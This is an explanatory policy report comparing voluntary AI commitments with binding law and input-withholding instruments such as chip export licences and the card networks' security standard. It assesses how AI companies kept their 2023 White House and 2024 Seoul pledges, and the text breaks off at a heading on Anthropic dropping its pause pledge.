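# Voluntary AI Governance and Binding Regulation: When Asking Is Enough and When It Is Not

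## Voluntary commitments and binding rules for AI: the background

AI governance is the effort to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, AI companies, standards bodies and international organisations all take part. Some of what they produce takes the form of voluntary commitments, which are published promises about conduct that no law requires anyone to make or keep. A binding rule is one that a state can enforce against those it covers, whether or not they agreed to it.

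Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six governance arrangements, including sentencing software in American courts and the EU's AI Act, and called the AI laboratories' voluntary commitments the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI systems. Whether such commitments are enough depends on what one wants a company to do. A developer gives up fairly little by publishing a test result, but it may lose a great deal by holding back a finished model while a rival releases one. The practical question is which behaviours developers will adopt when asked, and which require someone who can punish a developer or refuse it something it needs.

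### Frontier developers and their inputs

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In a May 2026 memo for the American think tank Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) listed seven frontier models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Laws need a more precise criterion than "most capable", and legislators have mostly used compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Under California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The EU's threshold is ten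 times lower, at 10²⁵, and EU officials can also designate models below it that they judge risky. Sexton cites counts by the research group Epoch AI showing that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025, while only a handful are thought to have passed California's.

Which companies count as frontier developers depends on the definition used. Mistral is on Sexton's list, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, estimate that the French company's compute falls below California's threshold, so they treat France as having no frontier developer. California's legislators expected their definition to become outdated, and from January 2027 a state department must assess every year whether it still identifies the frontier.

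A needed input is something an activity cannot do without at reasonable cost. A frontier AI developer has at least six: chips, cloud computing (chips in data centres that another company runs), electricity, capital, skilled staff and paying customers. Where a state requires permission to sell, that permission is a seventh.

The agreements signed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give an idea of how much computing capacity is involved. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's announcements, lists agreements with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another 5 gigawatts built on Google's own AI chips, and with SpaceX for capacity in two of its data centres. (The industry now measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly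 the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Anthropic also committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud services. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, was investing another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to come. Anthropic's suppliers therefore include one of its investors, Amazon, and a competitor in AI models, Google.

The money is on the same scale. On 26 October 2026 the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the filing shows that the company had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Future customers will have to cover much of the difference, but they have promised far less in return and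 can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It is harder to put a figure on staff, who do the research and, at Anthropic, also have some say over who controls the company. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, founders and employees together can overrule the Long Term Benefit Trust, the body that is to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have gone.

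Suppliers, investors, employees and customers have some leverage over a frontier developer, and most of them are private parties with no public mandate. Governments have intervened most visibly in the supply of chips, by requiring export licences.

### Four meanings of "voluntary"

People use the word "voluntary" for four arrangements that leave a company with quite different amounts of freedom.

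A company's own policy is the loosest kind of voluntary commitment, because the company writes it and can rewrite it. In June 2018, for example, Google's chief executive announced seven principles for the company's AI work (Marchant, 2019, *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Safety frameworks also began as company policies. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold.

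Companies can also make voluntary pledges to a government. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies promised, among other things, to let independent experts take part in testing their systems before release. Such a pledge gives the government no power to enforce it, but the government can later cite the text to the companies. Because rivals sign the same text on the same day, each knows what the others have promised.

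A technical standard is a specification that any organisation may adopt voluntarily. According to Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems. It sets out technical and organisational measures for governing AI inside an organisation. A customer can make certification a condition of doing business, and a legislature can cite a standard in a statute, which can make it compulsory without any change to its text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends it as a way to align different countries' rules.

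An opt-in code is voluntary only in that companies can choose whether to sign it. The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models, and *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) gives providers one way to show that they meet them. Signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, but companies that stay out have the same duties and must prove compliance some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories but is still bound by the Act.

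A law can require a document that companies first wrote voluntarily. California's legislature declared in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The statute now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, though they still decide much of what it contains.

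### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers use the older terms "hard law" and "soft law" for this distinction. Hard law is legislation and regulation. Marchant defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but "are not directly enforceable by government". Company policies, pledges and technical standards all fit this definition. An opt-in code is a soft-law instrument attached to a hard-law one.

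Soft law includes government programmes as well as industry self-regulation. *Soft law 2.0*, a review by researchers at Arizona State University, found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, and governments had initiated about a third of them. Most of the programmes were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle, and fewer than a tenth were standards.

The split between voluntary and binding rules is also crude. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaced it with three dimensions, each a matter of degree. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses, precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, and delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it. The ozone treaties show that these can vary separately. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was legally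 binding, but its language was mostly general and sometimes urged action rather than requiring it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was binding and precise but gave very little authority to any outside body. Technical standards are highly precise but impose little legal obligation.

The 2023 White House commitments score low on all three. They created no legal duty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found much of the wording vague. Nobody was assigned to monitor the companies.

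Abbott and colleagues explicitly ruled out reading such a profile as a forecast of how companies will behave. They defined legalization by the features of rules and procedures and left out effects, because a definition that already included compliance would make it impossible to ask whether harder law produces more of it. The same reasoning holds for AI, where an instrument's effect on conduct has to be measured separately from its legal form.

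A voluntary measure can gain force from people who control something the company wants. Marchant lists insurers who make cover conditional on a risk-management programme, funders who require grant recipients to follow a code of conduct, and enforcement agencies that treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. In 2019 these were mostly suggestions for AI, though some insurers had already set such conditions for nanotechnology.

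A country can have a good deal of AI law but little that binds the firms training the models. Schwab and colleagues read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Some governments had set up bodies to examine models, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on the results. The study covers only legal texts, so it doesn't show how companies behave under them.

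### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues note that the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. An executive order that President Biden issued later in 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023. Days later, the first AI summit, in Britain, produced the Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories according to the news site MeriTalk. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, frontier developers made voluntary safety commitments.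 The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In California that year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models, and convened a working group. The much narrower SB 53 was then meant to implement the group's recommendations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the companies' 2023 commitments stayed in place. At the Paris summit in February, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to join the declaration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the OECD opened a reporting framework the same month, under which companies publish how they follow the G7 code. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a few weeks after the code of practice appeared. Malta's data protection office, the IDPC,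 explained in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement would follow a year later for new models and two years later for older ones. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. On 11 December, President Trump signed an order that sought to limit the states' authority to regulate AI.

The federal instruments of 2026 have been voluntary. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess their models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. The administration had still not published that framework on 9 September, when advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of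 WH AI Framework*, 2026). Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. In December they agreed to deadlines for carrying it out (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A White House (2026) proposal to override state AI laws has not passed, so California's SB 53 remains in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that sells the same model in California and the EU is therefore subject to SB 53 and the AI Act, while the federal government relies on the developer's voluntary commitments.

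## Requesting, penalising and withholding: three kinds of instrument

A government that wants a developer to do something burdensome can ask for it, punish the developer for not doing it, or refuse the developer something until it does. A request asks for behaviour without attaching any penalty or refusal of its own. A penalty instrument lets the act happen and imposes a cost afterwards, such as a fine or damages. A withholding instrument denies an actor an input it needs until the actor meets a condition. The input holder is whoever can grant or refuse that input, whether a state or a firm.

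The 2023 White House commitments began as requests. A fine for breaking a statute is a penalty, and an export licence is a withholding instrument. One law can contain all three kinds of instrument.

### When each one changes behaviour

Suppose a company is deciding whether to hold back a finished model for a few more months of testing. The delay costs it an amount c. The company also gains something from the testing, b, because it finds faults early and looks careful to customers (b includes any effect on reputation). If the company simply compares expected gains and losses, it will go along with

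- a request if b ≥ c;
- a penalty instrument if b + pF ≥ c, where p is the chance that someone catches and punishes the company and F is the size of the penalty;
- a withholding instrument if b + h(V − A) ≥ c, where V is the value of the company's activity with the input, A is its value with the best substitute, and h is the chance that the holder really refuses.

A company that complies keeps the input and ends up with V + b − c. A company that doesn't comply loses the input with probability h, which leaves it with A; otherwise it keeps V. On average, it ends up with V − h(V − A). Complying is therefore at least as good when b + h(V − A) is at least c, which is the third condition. Substitution (replacing a withheld input with another source or method) raises A and so reduces what the holder can take away.

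Both p and h are the company's own estimates, so even a holder who intends to refuse gets nothing from a company that thinks the holder is bluffing, at least the first time.

In an example with invented numbers, the behaviour costs the company $50 million and brings it $10 million. A regulator has an even chance of catching a violation and can fine the company $1 million. An input holder controls something worth $500 million more to the company than the best substitute, and the company thinks there is a one in five chance that the holder would really refuse to supply it.

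The request fails because $10 million is less than $50 million. The penalty adds an expected $0.5 million, and the total of $10.5 million is still less than $50 million. Withholding instead adds 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million, which brings the total to $110 million, so the company complies. If a rival supplier offers a product that is nearly as good, V − A falls from $500 million to $100 million. Withholding then adds only $20 million, for a total of $30 million, and the company does not comply.

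The company must face another $40 million in expected losses. An 8 percent chance of refusal provides this if $500 million is at stake, but the chance has to be 40 percent if $100 million is at stake.

Withholding works better here partly because the fine is so small. With a 50 percent chance of punishment, a fine of $80 million would also have worked, and some laws allow far larger fines. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, calculated that the largest fine under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would be about $5.4 billion for a company with Meta's revenue. A company facing a fine of that size would comply even if it thought the chance of punishment was 1 percent.

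### Fines, prices and prohibitions

A company that faces the $1 million fine in the example will pay it as an ordinary operating expense and carry on. Whether that is a failure depends on what the fine was for, a distinction the American legal scholar Robert Cooter worked out in the 1980s.

In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) argued that lawyers tend to see law as a set of obligations backed by threats, that economists tend to see it as a set of official prices on behaviour that harms others, and that both views miss something. He defined a price as what someone pays for doing a permitted thing and a sanction as what someone suffers for doing a forbidden one. In his view, officials should use prices to make people take account of the costs they impose on others, and sanctions to stop people from doing what is wrong.

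Someone who wants a little more of a priced good pays a little more money, whereas someone who steps just over the line set by a sanction faces the full penalty. The Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 collection of reading notes that includes Cooter's article, describes how this difference affects behaviour. A typical sanction is more than large enough to deter most people, so few of them are close to indifferent about whether to comply. Making the sanction moderately larger or more frequent therefore changes little, but moving the line changes what many people do. With a price, many people are weighing costs against benefits at the margin, so a modest change in the price alters what some of them do.

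Cooter also argued that officials should forbid and punish when they know how people ought to behave but can't measure the harm in each case. If they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is right, they should charge for it. AI fits neither case well. Nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm from releasing an undertested model, which makes it hard to set a price. But officials are also unsure how much testing is enough, and they would need to know that to write a good prohibition.

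Cooter distinguishes a price, which varies with the harm done and ignores the offender's state of mind, from a sanction, which typically does the reverse. A flat $1 million fine for a deliberate violation therefore has the form of a sanction, but it is too small to create the jump in costs that makes sanctions work, so a company can treat it as a price.

Migotti (2024), in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that prices and fines are not equivalent in practice, even though both attach costs to actions. The formula b + pF ≥ c leaves out this difference, since F enters it as a cost like any other. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* suggests that the difference can matter. It reports an experiment in day-care centres that tested whether fining parents who collect their children late would make them more punctual. Six centres introduced the fine and four did not,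 and late collection increased where parents had to pay. In Living Economics' explanation, *Is a Fine a Price?*, a fine usually carries shame, but people can mistake a badly designed one for a price, and paying a price gives them a right to what they paid for.

In the formula, the fine added pF but lowered b, which includes the parents' wish not to impose on the staff. In the invented example, if a $1 million fine led the company's managers to see late testing as something they could pay for, and b fell from $10 million to $9 million as a result, the regulator would be slightly worse off than if it had only asked. Parents at a day-care centre are very different from AI companies, and a fall in b matters much less when the penalty is large. But the day-care result is a reason to be wary of adding a token fine to a request that already works fairly well.

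### What the formulas leave out

Penalties and refusals differ in at least three ways that matter to a regulator, although the formulas treat a dollar of expected penalty and a dollar of expected refusal as the same.

One difference between penalising and withholding is timing. A penalty comes after the act, and a fine doesn't undo any damage the act has caused. Someone who controls an input the activity needs can refuse to supply it and stop the activity before any harm occurs. This difference matters most for harms so large that no company could pay for them.

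Penalising and withholding also differ in who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that wants to fine a company has to find a violation and prove it, usually when the company knows far more about its own systems, so doubt favours the company. An applicant for a licence has to show that it meets the condition, and if the evidence is unclear, it does not get the licence.

The last advantage of withholding is that it depends less on the company's honesty. Penalties often depend on the company's own reports, and a company that expects punishment has a reason to word them carefully. A holder can refuse a dishonest applicant as easily as an honest one, provided it checks the condition itself or through someone it trusts. If it relies on the applicant's paperwork, this advantage mostly disappears.

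All three have drawbacks. A licensing scheme makes every company apply and wait, including those that would have behaved well unasked, whereas under a penalty instrument a company that behaves well never has to deal with the regulator. The holder will also make mistakes, and an honest company that is wrongly refused can lose the whole of V − A.

### What a holder needs

Few bodies can withhold anything that matters. The actor must need the input, and the input must come from few sources and be hard to replace. These conditions keep V − A large. The holder must also be able to see where the input goes, because otherwise a refused company can get it through a friend or a shell company. Finally, the holder must be able to withstand the consequences of refusing, usually lost sales or an angry ally. If it can't, others will notice, and h will be close to zero however firm its public statements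 are.

Two suppliers that each care quite a lot about safety can have less influence over a company than one would, unless they agree to act together or a government obliges them to. Suppose that in the earlier example, with $500 million at stake, two suppliers could each meet the company's whole need, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The company loses the input only if both refuse, which has a 4 percent chance of happening. Its expected loss is then $20 million, so it doesn't comply.

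Cloud computing is a useful test of these conditions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems once they are in use, describes proposals for compute providers to identify their customers, keep records, verify claims and enforce rules. Training suits this kind of oversight because the customers are large and identifiable and the jobs run for a long time, so a provider can see what it is delivering and to whom. Running a finished model is harder to police because it consists of a great many small requests, often generated by other programs.

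Substitutes are a further problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and small models now run on consumer hardware, so a user who has one doesn't need a cloud provider's permission. Ansari finds that working commercial technology already supports most of the mechanisms in the review, but that none of them is adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Controls on chips, one step further back in the supply chain, also face substitution problems.

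### Being binding and being able to withhold

Instruments differ in whether the law binds a company and in whether anyone can refuse the company something it needs. All four combinations exist, so instruments do not simply become more forceful as they become more legal, from promises to licences.

| | Someone can withhold a needed input | Nobody can withhold a needed input under it |
|---|---|---|
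| **Legally binding** | Export licences for AI chips | SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework |
| **Not legally binding** | The card networks' security standard | The 2023 White House commitments |

California can penalise a large developer that ignores SB 53, but the statute does not let the state decide whether the developer may train or release a model. No legislature gave the card networks authority over shops, but they can stop a shop from taking cards by withdrawing their approval. The insurers and research funders that Marchant describes, who attach conditions to cover or grants, have similar power if the recipient cannot get cover or funding elsewhere.

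The card standard is binding in the sense that businesses accept it by contract and courts enforce contracts. Unlike binding regulation, however, it applies only to businesses that have agreed to it.

### The card networks' security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, sets out how anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data must protect it. It grew out of a working group of the big American card networks and is now maintained by the PCI Security Standards Council, which the networks founded in 2006. The council has no legal authority and doesn't set the penalties for non-compliance. Each card brand decides those for itself, according to the council's *What are the fines and penalties assessed to companies for non-compliance* (2012).

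The networks do control access. According to Federal Reserve figures cited by Park and Hastings, cards account for 57 percent of American retail transactions, so a shop that can't take them loses a good deal of trade. The shop gets access through an acquiring bank, which handles its card payments under a contract with the networks and is supposed to make sure that the shop complies. This arrangement also applies to public bodies. The University of Virginia, a state institution, warns its departments that after a breach the card brands could revoke its ability to accept cards.

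Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program* (2024) makes the standard compulsory for every business in the chain, but the proof required depends on the business's size. Under the security rules Mastercard published in February 2025, a merchant with more than six million Mastercard transactions a year needs an annual assessment by an approved assessor. The smallest merchants must comply but don't have to prove it to Mastercard. A company that processes payments for others must validate its compliance to complete its registration, although a new company that falls short can submit a plan to fix the shortfall. A bank doesn't have to follow a rule if doing so would break local law, as long as it tells Mastercard promptly.

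The networks' power became visible in 2005. CardSystems Solutions, a company with 115 employees, processed card payments for more than 100,000 small and medium-sized merchants. That spring, Mastercard and some of the banks that issue its cards noticed a pattern of fraud and traced it to CardSystems, where an intruder had installed a program to export card data. The breach potentially exposed more than 40 million accounts. CardSystems had kept much of the data in violation of its agreements with the networks.

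Visa and American Express decided to drop CardSystems. According to InformationWeek's *Visa, Amex To Drop CardSystems*, Visa gave banks until 31 October to stop sending transactions through the company. Mastercard gave it until the end of August to comply with its rules. Mastercard's chief risk officer, quoted by ATM Marketplace, thought that cutting CardSystems off wasn't warranted, since it had corrected the problems behind the breach. Visa and Mastercard had much the same facts but reached different decisions, which suggests how hard it is for a company to estimate h in advance. Mastercard's leniency didn't make up for Visa's refusal, because merchants want to take both cards. Each network therefore controls a separate input that the company needs, and can do serious damage on its own.

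The effect on CardSystems was immediate. Its chief executive, John Perry, told a House Committee on Financial Services hearing in July 2005 that the company faced "imminent extinction" and would meet the standard by the end of the month (*Credit Card Data Processing*, 2006). Evan Hendricks, the publisher of *Privacy Times*, told the same hearing that Visa's was the only enforcement action after that year's series of data breaches. Visa and American Express had acted the day before the hearing, and Representative Carolyn Maloney suggested that the hearing was the reason. If she was right, politicians with no power over card contracts had raised h by asking questions in public.

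The case also exposes weaknesses in the scheme. Visa's earlier version of the standard required an outside assessment, and CardSystems had passed one. It had chosen the assessor from Visa's list and paid for the work, and Visa approved the company in June 2004. Investigators later found that CardSystems had been keeping the forbidden data since 1998. If the organisation that controls access relies on an auditor chosen by the applicant, its condition is only as good as that auditor. Visa has since tightened at least the investigation of breaches. Its *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) allows it to require a company to hire an approved forensic investigator who has done no work for the company in the past three years and who reports directly to Visa.

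The other weakness is that companies have a reason to hide problems if disclosing them leads to refusal. CardSystems had reported the breach to the FBI and its bank, and Perry argued that others would now think twice before doing the same. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Mastercard's enquiries had begun before the report, but the incentive is real. Refusing access at the outset avoids this problem, while withdrawing it after a breach works much more like a very large fine.

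The government's own enforcement came later. In February 2006 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that required a security programme and independent audits every two years for twenty years. The announcement mentions no fine. By then CardSystems had sold its assets to Pay By Touch, which kept processing payments for the same merchants.

But for most businesses the threat of refusal is remote, and many don't comply. Park and Hastings report that only 32.4 percent of organisations fully met the standard in 2022, down from 43.4 percent in 2020. (The figure for 2023 was 14.3 percent, but they attribute that to preparations for a new version.) They blame weak enforcement. The acquiring bank is supposed to police the merchant but earns money from the merchant's business, and may lose it by being strict.

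Their comparison with other rules deserves less weight. They give success rates of 92 percent for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and 87 percent for the GDPR, but they inferred both from the number of penalties, assuming that fewer penalties meant more compliance. A regulator that never punished anyone would score 100 percent by this method. Their 70 percent for the EU's network security directive is a projection of how many member states would write it into national law, not how many companies would obey it. Only the PCI DSS figure is based on measured compliance by organisations, and it counts a business that meets most but not all of the requirements as a failure.

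Even so, a scheme backed by the power to shut a shop out of card payments should do better than a third. The threatened loss is large enough, so the likely explanation is a very low h. According to Stripe's *PCI non-compliance fees*, a bank usually charges a merchant that hasn't validated its compliance $25 to $50 a month at first. After six months the charge can rise to between $5,000 and $100,000 a month, and the merchant may lose the right to take certain cards if there is a breach. In Cooter's terms, the everyday merchant faces a price, and a low one, with refusal a risk mainly after something has gone wrong.

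When a bank terminates a merchant, the networks limit substitution through a shared database, where banks list terminated merchants and their owners' names and addresses. This makes it harder for a merchant to open an account with another bank under a new name. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* notes that a bank can remove a merchant listed for breaking PCI DSS once it has verified full compliance. This is withholding in the strict sense, since the merchant can get the input back by meeting the condition.

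### Hard cases

Some instruments don't obviously fit any of the definitions, such as a government's offer of money to a developer on condition that it tests its models in a certain way. If the developer could carry on without the money, then the money isn't a needed input, and the offer is best treated as a request with a payment attached. The payment adds to b. In the invented example, a subsidy of $40 million would be just enough to secure compliance.

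For a laboratory that has come to depend on the same subsidy, the condition is a withholding instrument, because losing the subsidy would mean closing down. This is true even though the wording and the amount haven't changed. The classification therefore depends on the recipient as well as the text, and it can change as a company becomes more or less dependent.

Public procurement works similarly. A government department may refuse to buy models from developers that won't accept outside testing. A developer needs paying customers, but it seldom needs any particular one. If a government contract is worth $20 million in profit to the company in the example, even the certainty of losing it brings the total only to $30 million, and the company will give up the contract. A supplier that sells almost entirely to the armed forces would have to comply. The condition may also cover less than it seems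 to, since a developer can test the version it sells to the government and leave its other products untested.

The hardest case is a request from someone who holds a licence power. Suppose officials who decide on export licences write to a developer and ask for early access to its next model. The letter contains no threat, so by definition it is a request, but the developer knows that the same officials decide on its licences. If a refused licence would cost the company $500 million, believing there is an 8 percent chance of refusal is enough to make it agree to something it would otherwise have turned down. An American export order in June 2026 covered two Claude models, so developers have some reason to think the chance is above zero.

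Such a letter is best described as a request with a background threat, meaning that binding rules or refusal may follow if voluntary conduct falls short. A developer that agrees may do so because the behaviour was worth it anyway (b ≥ c) or because it was thinking about its licences, and outsiders can't tell which. Public statements don't help much, since neither the company nor the officials have much reason to mention the threat. Better evidence is how companies respond to a similar request from someone with no power over them, or whether they keep up the behaviour after the power has lapsed.

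## What AI companies did with their voluntary commitments

Outsiders have checked the White House commitments of 2023 more closely than any other voluntary AI pledges. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had kept its promises. The companies made eight commitments: to attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards), reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

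### How the 16 companies scored

The White House had not specified what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues set their own criteria. They divided the commitments into 30 excerpts to use as indicators and scored each company yes or no on every one, making 480 judgments. A yes required documents that the company itself had released by 31 December 2024, not press reports or leaks.

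OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. The average score was a little over half. The final published paper reports a mean of 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results, but the 16 scores it lists average 52.5 percent.

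Companies did far better on some promises than on others:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses its models are not suited to | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
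| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for reporting capabilities, because customers want to know what a model can do before paying for it. Describing an insider-threat programme does not attract customers.

Model-weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but 17 percent matches the individual scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of three points each. Rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities had the second-lowest average, at 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. These low scores are harder to excuse, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.

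### What these scores can show

A "no" means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that they found the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may protect its weights well but, for good security reasons, not disclose how. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

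The scores can also overstate what companies did. Eight of the 16 companies make no audio or image models, but each received full marks, four of the 30 points, for marking AI-generated audio and images. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even where the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

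Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76 percent of the items before discussing the rest. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. Most of the difficulty came from the wording of the commitments, which made it hard to say, for example, what a company must do to have "advanced privacy".

Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven that signed first, in July 2023, scored an average of 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged in the low to mid forties. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score partly reflects which companies the White House approached first, and is weak evidence of the effect of asking.

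Journalists had reached similar conclusions a year after the signing. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report faults but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so vague that these schemes arguably met it.

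### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check, because they required a document by a set date. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the developer could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

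Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, so these three already had frameworks when they promised to publish them. The others are better evidence that asking had an effect. More than half of all the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR (2025) listed all twelve in March of that year, so most of them appeared within weeks of the deadline.

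xAI produced only a draft in time. It then set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that as well, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. It has since published one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise, and named Meta, Mistral and xAI among them.

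Eight signatories are missing from METR's list of published frameworks. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document meets the terms the companies had agreed to. The other six are Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. More than two years after Seoul, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a framework. The delay seems to have had few consequences for either company.

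### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a weak one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

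Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so AI companies' low marks are unsurprising. It is fairer to compare AI companies with the best of what they already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

The frameworks' wording is a bigger problem than their scores. Most of the companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and they often don't make clear who makes the final decision. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider who reads such a framework can't predict what the company will do when a model reaches a threshold, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitment. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions without a clear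 justification.

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 assesses companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

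Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These are reasons to treat the letter grades with some caution. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic has explained its own change.

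### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

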